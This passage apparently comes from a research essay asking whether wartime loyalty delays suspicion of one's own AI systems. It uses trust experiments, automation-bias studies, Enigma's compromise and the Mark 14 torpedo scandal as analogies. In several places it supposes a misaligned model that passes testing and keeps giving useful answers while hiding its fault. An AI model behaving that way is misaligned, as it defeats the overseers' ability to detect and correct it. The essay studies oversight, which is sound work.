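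If people at war behaved like this, a misaligned home model might get less mercy than an enemy one. There are several reasons for doubt. The evidence that competition made the difference was only just statistically significant. Outsiders also had more trust to regain, because competing students had punished them more heavily before the apology. And students competed as individuals, not as groups, for a prize that would go to whoever collected the most tokens, which is more like rivalry between colleagues than like war.

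That last difference may matter a good deal. In *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, Weisel and Zultan (2021) varied only how the instructions presented a conflict between groups. When the conflict was presented as a threat to the whole group, cooperative people contributed to their group 55% of the time, compared with 33% without a conflict. When it was presented as a threat to each individual, contributions fell from 61% to 31%. An official who fears for her country may therefore treat a colleague's failings quite differently from one who fears for her job.

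The students in the trust game also knew their partner had cheated them, because they saw the tokens disappear. A black sheep effect can start only after people have noticed the misbehaviour. It might lead a ministry to punish a model severely once somebody had shown it was misaligned, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone discover the misalignment.

### Machines as teammates

All of this concerns people's attitudes to other people, and it applies to AI only if people treat a machine as one of their own. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, found that people do this to some extent. She put 81 students into teams of two humans and two robots, and each team competed against a similar one at guessing prices. After each round, a member of the winning team supposedly chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear. The experimenter told the students that the robots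 disliked the noise about as much as humans did.

The students gave quieter blasts to their own robots than to the humans on the other team, whether the robot was a small humanoid that talked or a disc on wheels that only beeped. They gave their human teammates the quietest blasts, so they did not treat the robots as full members of the team. Students who found their robot teammates more useful also tended to give them quieter blasts. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* likewise describes four experiments in which people sided with their own team's robots over the other team's as strongly as they sided with their own team's humans over the other team's.

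People may spare a robot from noise without believing what it says. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) measured both how much people liked a robot and how much they relied on it. In their main experiment, 72 psychology students in Sydney tried to follow an object hidden under one of three moving cups, while two identical robots took turns giving advice. The researchers told the students that psychologists at their own university had designed one robot's software and that engineers in South Africa had designed the other's. The robots' advice was right either 90% or 70% of the time.

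Students showed a black sheep effect when their own university's robot performed poorly. They rated it as less intelligent and less trustworthy than a foreign robot that performed poorly, and they sat further away from it. Yet they followed its advice about as often as that of a home robot that performed well. Only the foreign robot lost influence when it performed poorly. A ministry's staff could similarly complain about their planning model and keep following its recommendations, so complaints about a model don't prove that anyone is checking it.

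Steain and colleagues never told the students which answers were correct, so the students had no firm grounds for ignoring a poor robot. It may have looked to them like one that disagreed a lot. In an earlier experiment with only 18 students, both robots advised on every round. Students changed their answer 54% of the time when both robots agreed on a different answer, compared with 22% when a single robot disagreed with them. Two AI models trained on similar data can share a fault, so a ministry that used one to check the other might trust their agreement too much.

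### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest test of it in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

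People who knew least about AI changed their answer on its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Many officers and officials who use AI without having studied it may be in that middle group. These percentages include good advice as well as bad, so they measure how readily people deferred to the AI rather than how often it misled them.

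Deference also depended on how the adviser was described. People deferred most to the human analyst when the adviser was said to have undergone extensive testing and training, but more to the AI when these were still under way. This is a little worrying because armed forces may use unfinished tools in wartime.

The experiment can't show whether war changes any of this, because it always put the AI on the participant's own side and didn't vary the level of threat. Accidents suggest that the content of the advice may matter as much as its source. Horowitz and Kahn mention the accidents of 2003 in which faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen. The crews' practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the opposite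 error. By their account, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In each case the people in charge acted on the judgment that the aircraft was hostile, whether that judgment came from the machine or from them. A few accidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that people at war may trust a machine when it confirms the threat they expect and overrule it when it doesn't. If so, people would take longer to suspect a misaligned targeting model that wrongly identified too many targets as hostile than one that missed real enemies.

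### The nationality of a model

A few recent studies have examined whether people trust AI less when it comes from a rival country. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with a model after learning its supposed national origin. Before the conversation, they placed less interpersonal trust in a model labelled Chinese. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, the label did not significantly affect how far the model changed their minds. Suspicion of a foreign model may therefore fade once people find it useful, at least in peacetime.

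Polling shows a clearer preference for domestic AI. In a survey by the research firm Public First, reported by The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, and 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust American models.

Yet when people say they trust a model, they may be thinking about who can read their messages rather than how the model behaves. In interviews with Chinese users for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student said she preferred the Chinese model DeepSeek because she suspected that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. She was careful about both models, but this fear of compromise or surveillance would not lead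 her to ask whether either was pursuing a goal of its own.

### From students and faces to officials and models

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, but in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, against 9.0% for the civilians. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

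Results from students may therefore overstate how easily a faulty machine would mislead an officer. The researchers think the cadets' training helped, but they can't prove it, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Both groups also rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some participants may have done so because they were confident in their own first answer, but the figure doesn't suggest a general habit of obeying machines.

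The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' caution about less-tested systems is sensible with an ordinary tool, but it gives less protection against misalignment, because a misaligned model can do well in testing, as the agent in the coin game did. An officer who had learned to trust well-tested systems would trust such a model too.

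Findings about faces are harder to apply to AI models. Becker and colleagues showed students faces that were each marked with a letter giving the correct answer, and the students only had to read it in time. A misaligned model has no such mark, so investigators must first work out what to look for. The students also had only 1.5 seconds to answer, while a ministry may have weeks, along with logs and outside experts. Their answers are a better guide to which of two alarming reports an analyst would pick up first than to what she would conclude after a proper investigation.

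None of these researchers varied both the level of threat and who owned a faulty AI system, as a direct test would. Researchers could give officers the same thin report about a planning model whose recommendations nobody can explain. Half would read that the model was the enemy's and half that it was their own, in a scenario set either in peacetime or a month into a war. The officers would then say how much more evidence they wanted before treating the model as a threat. If the wartime scenario made them ask for more evidence about their own model but not about the enemy's, that would support the strong form of the claim. If they asked for just as much evidence about their own model in peacetime, the cause would be something other than war.

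## The German navy's trust in its Enigma cipher

Between 1941 and 1945 the German navy had to decide several times whether its own Enigma cipher machine was still secure. Its submarines, the U-boats, kept meeting enemies who seemed to know where they would be, and convoys kept avoiding them. Each time, the navy's investigators concluded that Enigma was secure, although the Allies were reading messages encrypted with it for much of the war.

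### What the machine did

Enigma looked like a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters and then through a set of wired rotors, and a different letter lit up. The rotors moved as he typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. Anyone with the same machine and the same settings, known as the key, could reverse the process. A naval operator used three of eight rotors in a set order, which allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. The plugboard multiplied these by about 140 trillion.

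British codebreakers at Bletchley Park couldn't try every Enigma setting, so they guessed a stretch of the original message, called a crib, and used machines called bombes to rule out settings that could not have produced the enciphered text. From June 1941, they read messages in the main naval key with the help of captured documents.

Admiral Karl Dönitz directed the U-boats from shore by radio, so the Allies could steer convoys around them when they could read his orders. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the Allied victory at sea. The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946) attributes the loss of a very large number of submarines to the insecure cipher. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare gives more weight to radar, long-range aircraft and extra escorts. According to this history, two convoys in three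 escaped detection in August and September 1942, when the Allies could not read the U-boats' messages, but fewer than half did in early 1943, when they often could. The German investigators' rival explanations were therefore partly true, which made them harder to dismiss.

### The inquiry of 1941 and the fourth rotor

In the weeks after the battleship *Bismarck* sank in May 1941, the Royal Navy caught several of the tankers and supply ships that supported German warships in the Atlantic. In late September, a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats had arranged by radio to meet. Dönitz asked for an investigation, and Admiral Erhard Maertens, the navy's communications chief, judged the cipher secure. Another senior officer, Kurt Fricke, argued that British ship movements gave no sign that Britain was reading German messages. *The German Navy Evaluates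 Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) describes an evaluation that found no problem.

Dönitz remained suspicious, and according to *Triton Strikes Back*, a post on an aviation forum, he insisted on better security. On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. The extra rotor's 26 positions raised the number of possible starting positions for each arrangement from 17,576 to 456,976. Bletchley Park's bombes could not handle the increase, and the Allies could no longer read the Atlantic U-boat traffic until December, when documents from a sinking U-boat helped the codebreakers break the cipher again.

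This precaution helped the U-boats more than any of the inquiries did. It is also the best evidence that the navy did not trust its cipher blindly, since a navy with no doubts would hardly have changed it. But the navy improved the machine without accepting that anyone had broken the old one, so it had little reason to ask, ten months later, whether someone had broken the new one too.

### Radar, spies and a warning from Washington

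For two and a half weeks in January 1943, U-boats searching the North Atlantic routes to Britain found no convoys. In February, apart from chance sightings, only single boats at the ends of patrol lines found any, as if the convoys were steering around the lines. Allied destroyers also surprised a U-boat refuelling an Italian submarine far from any destroyer base or normal convoy route.

Some of the most awkward evidence came from the navy's own codebreakers, the B-Dienst, who were reading Allied estimates of U-boat positions. One report in April placed 20 submarines in an area where a group of 18 was operating.

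Dönitz again asked Maertens about the cipher, and Maertens again judged it secure. According to Weapons and Warfare, he had several reasons. The British reports attributed their information to direction finding, which locates a ship from its radio transmissions. Papers from a French Resistance agent's radio station showed that spies were reporting when U-boats left port. British information about two groups of U-boats was also less exact than deciphered orders would have been. At worst, he thought, the Allies had captured some cipher material and read a few messages.

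This reasoning was not foolish, but it assumed that the Allies would reveal a broken cipher by being precise or by naming their source, when they had good reason to hide that they had broken it.

Maertens also had some luck. On February 2 the Germans had found a new kind of radar in a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. It used a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, while the U-boats' warning receivers were tuned to about 1.5 metres, so an aircraft could find a surfaced U-boat without alerting it. Dönitz wrote in his war diary that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the enemy seemed to be getting U-boat positions mainly from airborne radar.

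Dönitz still wasn't satisfied. In late April another deciphered Allied report placed five U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for several days, which direction finding could not easily explain. He called this disquieting. A few days later he dismissed Maertens, partly for other reasons, but the replacement, Maertens's chief of staff Ludwig Stummel, also maintained that Enigma was unbreakable. By June, after losses had forced the U-boats off the main North Atlantic routes, Dönitz was telling the Japanese ambassador that a new Allied direction-finding system was the cause.

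That summer the German navy turned its search to the U-boats' own equipment. The US Navy's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes the Germans as obsessed with the idea that the Allies were detecting radiation from the U-boats' receivers. The Germans also investigated whether the Allies were using infra-red detectors. Their suspicion of the receivers was a clear and sensible case of inward vigilance, but they suspected the wrong device.

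On August 10, 1943, a message arrived through Switzerland saying that the Americans had been deciphering the orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), a blog post based on an archived U-boat log, gives the source as a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department. It is unclear whether he was a German agent or had talked to Swiss officials who passed the news on. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of a book by the historian Rebecca Ratcliff, says that Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that Enigma had been broken until the British government announced it in 1974.

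The warning contradicts the Army Security Agency, which wrote in 1946 that not even a hint had reached Germany through its agents. The agency itself describes another hint, from a prisoner in North Africa who told his captors that Britain and America were jointly running a very large collection of IBM machines. Nobody followed it up. But a wartime intelligence service receives many alarming reports, and most are wrong. The Swiss message did not explain how the Americans were doing it, and the cipher specialists thought it impossible.

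The naval security department replied that the Allies could not be reading the cipher continuously, but that they might have taken cipher material from a sunken U-boat. It ordered operators to change their settings based on the keyword "Andromeda". Operators opened a sealed envelope and used the letters of the word inside to shift the day's settings. In an example from an Allied study, the word was DANZIG. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the operator added 4 to the number of each rotor, starting again at 1 after 8. Other letters shifted the remaining settings.

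Someone who had captured the original key would then need to try only 208 combinations (8 rotor orders times 26 sets of plug connections). The department chose this remedy because it had believed the least alarming version of the warning. The change would inconvenience someone with a stolen key, but it was no extra obstacle for Bletchley Park, which worked out keys from the messages and could work out the shifted one in the same way.

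### The keepers as judges

Maertens and Stummel ran the service whose cipher they were judging. According to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G, one section of Stummel's staff handled naval ciphers and their security, and another intercepted foreign signals. In August 1943 the staff gained a section to study how the Allies were locating U-boats, by radar or other devices. Stummel was therefore in charge of the cipher, its security and the search for other explanations of how the Allies were finding U-boats.

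The German navy had some reason to have one bureau both attack foreign naval systems and protect its own, since people who break ciphers ought to know how ciphers fail. *German Cryptologic Effort*, an American intelligence history, shows that the navy's cipher bureau had combined the two jobs since before the war. But the navy drew the wrong lesson from its codebreakers' experience, at one point reasoning that Enigma must be secure because they could not break the American naval cipher machine.

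The way the navy tested the cipher was more damaging. According to *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a Napoleon vs Wellington blog post that draws on historians of the inquiries, investigators first looked for stolen or captured material, then tried to rule out the cipher itself. They tested it under artificial conditions, never with real radio traffic. The Army Security Agency reached the same conclusion in 1946. Real messages contained routine phrases, which Bletchley Park needed as cribs. An investigator who studied only the number of possible settings would find Enigma very strong, as in theory it was.

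By July 1944, the Allies had been running machines to solve Enigma for years. In a report that month, German naval investigators accepted that an enemy could solve the cipher with an extraordinary investment in machinery, and said they could imagine a suitable machine. They had not built one because the question did not seem to justify the effort.

In 1944 Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein of the naval security service made a serious attempt to break Enigma and showed how to solve it from a 25-letter crib (a piece of known or guessed plaintext). For the three-rotor army version, he proposed a catalogue of 70,000 punched cards. The Army Security Agency estimated that testing one crib would have taken about 220 hours of machine sorting, or about a day with ten machines. The naval specialists then accepted that a solution was possible in theory.

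Dönitz could also have tested Enigma independently by using it to order a meeting in an empty part of the ocean and sending an aircraft to see whether Allied warships came. The test could have misled him, since the Allies often avoided acting on a deciphered message unless they had another plausible source. He would still have learned more from several such traps than from another study of the number of settings.

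The navy's choice of judge does not explain everything, because the German army also went on using Enigma, although its own codebreakers were more suspicious. They studied Enigma throughout the war and interrogated Poles about how Poland had solved the pre-war version. The Germans had found three of their own messages, deciphered, in Poland in 1939, and the army's codebreakers reopened the case in 1942 and 1943. They decided that the weakness lay in how operators had signalled their settings. This was partly right, but that procedure had changed in 1940, so they thought the problem was over.

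At the time of the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, an intelligence officer told General Martini, the German air force's chief signal officer, that he doubted Enigma. Martini gave a rare numerical estimate of his trust, lowering his confidence in the cipher's security from 100% to 80%. The air force kept using Enigma, which may have been reasonable, since replacing the machine in the middle of a war would have been slow and disruptive. But a one-in-five chance that the enemy was reading air force orders was surely enough to justify a trial attack on real messages.

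The Germans kept developing new cipher machines, and the Army Security Agency thought that one improved type of rotor would probably have kept the Allies out after 1942 if Germany had produced enough of them. As in 1942, the navy also strengthened its cipher without concluding that it was weak. Despite his public confidence, Stummel prepared to give each U-boat its own key. By February 1945 individual keys carried almost all the U-boat command's operational traffic, and Bletchley Park solved only three of them, for brief periods. That same month Dönitz told Hitler that the Allies found the U-boat groups through radar and betrayal.

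### Naval Cypher No. 3

Britain made a similar mistake at the same time. Its Naval Cypher No. 3 carried most of the British and American messages about Atlantic convoys. A codebook turned words into four-figure groups, and an operator disguised these with numbers from a long printed table. If many messages used the same part of a table, an enemy could compare them and work out the original groups. Traffic rose sharply after the United States entered the war in December 1941, and distinctive call signs helped the Germans identify it.

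The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) found that Germany had at times read as much as 80% of the messages it intercepted in this cipher during 1942. From February to June 1943, the B-Dienst could read the Admiralty's daily signal on U-boat positions almost every day. Decrypted reports like these added to Dönitz's doubts about Enigma and gave him some of his best evidence about its security.

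By their own account, the Admiralty's experts had worried about their system since America entered the war, and they replaced its main table more and more often, every ten days by February 1943. But they kept using the codebook because they had no substitute, and there were too few American machines to equip British ships. The Admiralty's review of itself calls the difficulties unavoidable. Weapons and Warfare is harsher, saying that specialists had raised concerns about this kind of table in 1940 and devised a replacement by 1941, but that it did not reach the whole Royal Navy until the middle of 1943. It also says that the Admiralty took the surprise achieved in North Africa as proof that its ciphers were secure, much as Fricke had reasoned in 1941.

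By the same account, the British learned from deciphered Enigma messages in December 1942 that Germany was reading the cipher, but it took another five months to prove it to everyone's satisfaction. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, an American naval history, follows the work of the Atlantic Section, a group of US Navy codebreakers who read U-boat messages. On the night of February 18, 1943, they saw three groups of U-boats rearrange themselves within half an hour to catch a convoy that had just changed course. They warned their superiors eight days later, but could not compare the German orders with the convoy's messages, which they did not have.

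In May a German order gave the position of another convoy, HX 237. Once the section gained access to the convoy files, it found the Allied message that the Germans had read. The positions in the order and the message, given for the same minute, were less than two nautical miles apart, and the speeds were 9.3 and 9.5 knots. The British had meanwhile also concluded that the Germans were reading the cipher, and the two Allied navies replaced it on June 10.

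*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, from the same series, explains why it took so long to prove the compromise. A careful enemy acts in ways that other sources of information could explain, and few people want to order a burdensome change of ciphers on suspicion alone. The complete convoy messages were also scattered among offices that did not share them. These obstacles would have slowed any navy, whatever its country's form of government.

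The Allies had the great advantage of being able to read German orders and look for their own words in them. Germany could not read the high-grade Allied systems that carried the Enigma secrets, and it lost access even to the U-boat reports when Naval Cypher No. 3 went out of use. So the Allies' success doesn't show that they were more willing to doubt themselves. The proof that their cipher was broken came from people whose job was to read the enemy's messages, while those responsible for the cipher had mostly managed its weakness without removing it.

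Codebreaking could also take resources away from security. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *The Enigma Traitors*, the British worried that Germany might break the Typex cipher machines their army used in North Africa, so they decided to supply improved ones. They then found that codebreakers at Bletchley Park were using dozens of the scarce new machines.

### A fault with an enemy behind it

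Enigma was compromised by an enemy, not misaligned, so suspicion of the enemy could have found the cause, and nearly did. The Germans wanted to know how the Allies were finding their U-boats, and codebreaking was one possible answer. An official in Washington knew that the Allies were reading Enigma, and Allied behaviour at sea gave signs of it. A misaligned model might leave no such evidence, because no enemy need know about the fault.

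Enigma gave its operators no sign of trouble, since messages arrived promptly and deciphered correctly. A misaligned model may likewise go on giving useful answers. The evidence that the cipher had been broken lay in later events at sea, which always had another possible explanation.

The war supplied many of those explanations, and radar was a particularly good one because the Allies really were using it. This supports the claim that people at war blame the enemy for faults in their own instruments. But the war also prompted the inquiries, since Dönitz would have had little reason to ask if his U-boats had not been missing convoys and being sunk. In peacetime, the German navy might have trusted Enigma just as much and investigated it less. A better test of wartime trust is a weapon that fails with no enemy involved, as American submarine torpedoes did from 1941 to 1943.

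## American submarine torpedoes, 1941 to 1943

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three separate faults. The Bureau of Ordnance, the office in Washington responsible for the navy's weapons, had developed it at its own station in Newport, Rhode Island. The navy needed 21 months of war to find and fix all three faults. The case is closer to misalignment than Enigma was, because the Japanese had nothing to do with the faults and suspecting Japan would not have revealed the cause.

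### Three faults, each hiding the next

The Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than its crews set it. Its depth mechanism measured water pressure through an opening near the tail, where the flow of water past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure. The mechanism registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. This error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. The Bureau had also made the warhead heavier without adding the same weight to the practice heads.

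Newport missed the error because its depth recorder also worked by pressure. According to a Naval Submarine League article, the recorder sat at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount, so the two instruments' readings matched. A still-water tank test would have found nothing wrong with either. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which gave a rough measure of the true depth. But ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own wartime history, admits that the station discounted the nets when they disagreed with the recorder.

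The Mark 6 exploder, which set off the warhead, was also faulty. Its designers wanted it to sense how a ship disturbed the earth's magnetic field and fire underneath the ship, where the hull has no armour. It responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field, which are sharpest where the earth's field points steeply downwards, as at Newport. Nearer the equator the field lies flatter, and the exploder often fired early or not at all.

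A torpedo that struck the hull should have exploded anyway, because the Mark 6 also contained a contact mechanism. This had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots a square hit produced nearly twice the force. That was enough to bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so the mechanism sometimes missed the percussion caps. Glancing hits were gentler and set off the torpedo more often than the square hits captains aimed for.

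Nobody could tell that the magnetic exploder was unreliable while torpedoes were passing far beneath their targets. Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, they entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short, which could look like a hit through a periscope. The extent of the contact mechanism's failures became clear only after the navy switched off the magnetic feature. Two faults could also cancel out, as when a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran too deep and the magnetic exploder damaged the ship from below.

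### The captains and the Bureau

*Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) recounts that on December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit none, though her captain, Jacobs, had set up the last four shots perfectly. Jacobs had the torpedoes' magnetic feature switched off and got into considerable trouble for it. During the first weeks of fighting off Luzon in the Philippines, submarines made 45 attacks with at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships.

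In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to investigate. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, quotes a staff officer who was there. According to the officer, while the crew prepared a torpedo, the Bureau's expert turned its gyroscope backwards and told him to lock it in place. The officer noticed and corrected it. He says the expert found no fault with the crew's procedures, yet wrote a report blaming the crews for everything. This is one side's account of a bitter quarrel, but the Bureau did keep insisting that the torpedoes ran at their set depth.

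The Bureau had some reason to know better, because Newport's own tests in October 1941 had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep. Nobody told the submarine commands. After further tests, the Bureau announced the four-foot error in April 1942 and blamed it on the light practice heads, which were only part of the cause.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in Western Australia, decided to measure for himself how deep the torpedoes ran. His staff strung a fishing net across a bay at Albany. On June 20 the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for ten feet at the net from 850 yards, and it cut the net at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says that three shots over two days were off by an average of 11 feet. By then American submarines had fired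 more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes properly. Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, then intervened, and on August 1 the Bureau accepted that the error was ten feet.

### Early explosions and duds

Captains began to report torpedoes exploding before they reached the target. They thought about 10% of their torpedoes did this, while the Bureau of Ordnance estimated no more than 2% from combat reports. On April 9, 1943, the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded early and only lightly damaged one of the carriers.

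Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, told a conference that if the Bureau couldn't supply torpedoes that worked, somebody should design a boat hook for ripping the plates off enemy ships. According to War History Online's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal of 1941-43*, the Bureau then agreed to study the exploder. Decoded Japanese radio messages also described the early explosions, which gave Lockwood stronger evidence than his captains' reports alone. He used both to persuade Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, to order the magnetic feature switched off on June 24, 1943.

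Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who now commanded submarines in Australia, had worked on the exploder as a young officer and kept using it until at least December. He feared that if his submarines gave it up too, the navy would abandon a promising idea for the rest of the war. When he finally had to give it up, he wrote in his diary that the long battle had ended in defeat, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*.

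On July 24, 1943, the submarine *Tinosa*, commanded by Dan Daspit, intercepted the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Daspit crippled the tanker with his first shots. He then fired nine more torpedoes at it, one at a time, while it could not move, and none exploded. According to NavSource, he fired 15 in all, and only two worked. He took his one remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where examiners found it in good condition.

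Lockwood again ran experiments. On August 31 a submarine fired three torpedoes at an underwater cliff off an uninhabited Hawaiian island. The third failed to explode, and a diver attached a line to the live warhead so the crew could haul it up and take it apart. The guide pins had bent. To confirm the cause, Lockwood's men dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. An object dropped from about 94 feet reaches 46 knots, so they could reproduce a square hit without a submarine or a target ship. The Bureau got the same result by firing torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter firing mechanism from aluminium alloy, which the Bureau adopted together with a stronger spring.

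### What turned suspicion on the torpedo

The crews endangered by the faults could also observe them. A torpedo that exploded early or bounced off a hull could reveal the submarine's presence and get the crew killed. The captain could watch the shot through his periscope and his sound operator could hear the torpedo strike the hull, whereas Enigma's operators had no such signs of trouble.

The Mark 15 torpedo used by the navy's destroyers had the same exploder as the submarines' torpedo and most of the same problems, but destroyer crews had fewer chances to fire it in the early months. Cox says that the navy took longer to detect the Mark 15's problems and solved them only after the submariners had identified theirs. Crews therefore seem to have needed many shots with visible results before they could recognise a pattern.

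But complaints alone were not enough. Rear Admiral Robert English heard much the same complaints at Pearl Harbor in 1942 as Lockwood did in Australia, and he sided with the Bureau. Lockwood had the authority to expend torpedoes on a test and was willing to use it. The net also gave him an inexpensive, independent check. A major who doubts her ministry's planning model may likewise achieve nothing unless someone senior is willing to commit resources to a test.

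The captains' reports could also mislead. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command reported only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. It also reported over 600 hits, a better record than the British, Germans or Japanese could claim. Many of those hits were imaginary. According to the Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, American submarine captains claimed to have sunk 211 ships in 1942, but Japanese records examined after the war showed only 109.

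Some captains made the record less reliable while trying to protect themselves. According to NavWeaps, many left port with the magnetic exploder active, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. Cox adds that some then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. Staff who quietly work around a faulty AI model could mislead its developers in the same way.

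The Bureau had some reason to doubt the captains. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same waters reported fewer than 10%. Poor aim could reasonably explain some of this difference, but the Bureau kept blaming it for far too long, and several captains lost their commands.

### What delayed the answer

A torpedo cost about $10,000 in the 1930s, when the navy had little money, and few people wanted to destroy one in a test. In 1926 Newport fired two torpedoes with magnetic exploders at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. The Bureau counted this as a success and did not repeat the test before the war. In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either, and nobody checked how deep the torpedoes ran. After Pearl Harbor torpedoes were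 so scarce that captains had orders to rely on the magnetic exploder, which was supposed to sink a ship with a single shot.

As with Enigma, the people responsible for the torpedo also judged it. Newport had held a monopoly on developing and producing torpedoes since 1923, and it had explained away earlier warnings. In 1938 half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned in an exercise off California. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. A year later Newport reported unexplained early explosions, and a visiting physicist told the Bureau that its engineers at Newport were not testing the exploder properly. The changes the Bureau ordered were inadequate.

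Secrecy, more than any of this, linked the fault to vigilance against the enemy. The Bureau feared that an enemy who knew about the magnetic exploder would find a defence against it, so it hid the device from its own fleet until the summer of 1941. Submarines carried a dummy version, the Mark 5, instead. Meanwhile, Britain, Germany and Italy developed their own magnetic exploders. Suspicion of foreign navies had kept the only people likely to discover the fault from using the device. A ministry that tells few people how its AI model works, for fear of the enemy, could miss faults in the same way.

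Yet the Bureau was no quicker to believe bad news about the enemy's weapons. In 1940 a Japanese informant told the American naval attaché in Tokyo about a torpedo with a longer range, higher speed and larger warhead than any other known. Naval intelligence trusted the source, but the Bureau rejected the report because it did not believe Japan could build a better torpedo than the United States. The torpedo was real and later sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers. In both cases the Bureau demanded too much evidence because it was confident in its own engineering. This is contrary to the claim that a country at war suspects the enemy's systems more readily than its own.

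The case also counts against the claim that war prolongs such faults. War exposed the magnetic exploder's problems in less than two years, after they had gone unsolved through 15 years of peace. This was largely because the Navy fired torpedoes far more often in wartime. The Naval Submarine League article suggests that the US Navy fired more live torpedoes at enemy ships in December 1941 than it had fired for any purpose in its entire previous history. The outbreak of war would do much less to expose faults in a planning model that officers already use every day in peacetime.

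### The German torpedo crisis

The German navy had much the same experience two years earlier. In September 1939 the submarine *U-39* fired three torpedoes with magnetic exploders at the British carrier *Ark Royal*. All three exploded early, and the carrier's escorts found and sank the submarine. According to *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010), when Dönitz complained about such failures, the institute that tested torpedoes replied that captains were probably making excuses for bad aim.

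During the invasion of Norway in April 1940, Günther Prien, one of Germany's most celebrated captains, fired eight torpedoes at stationary British transports and hit nothing. He later told Dönitz that he couldn't be expected to fight with a "dummy rifle". Nedelchev reports in *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis* that 30% to 35% of torpedo attacks in the campaign failed.

Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, appointed a commission on April 20, five days after Prien's attack. By May 1 tests had shown that the contact exploder was badly designed. The navy had accepted it before the war after two test shots, both only partly successful. In July Raeder relieved Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, who had run the testing institute, and sent the case for prosecution. In December 1941 a court acquitted one vice admiral and convicted Wehr and two technical officials, who each served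 about six months.

The Germans moved faster partly because so many failures had occurred within a few weeks, and because Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, kept statistics and could press Raeder directly. Losses in Norway had also left the submarines with little to do, so Dönitz's headquarters had time to work on the problem. Raeder was less convinced than his actions suggest, and had a passage added to Dönitz's war diary attributing most of the poor results to ordinary misses in difficult conditions.

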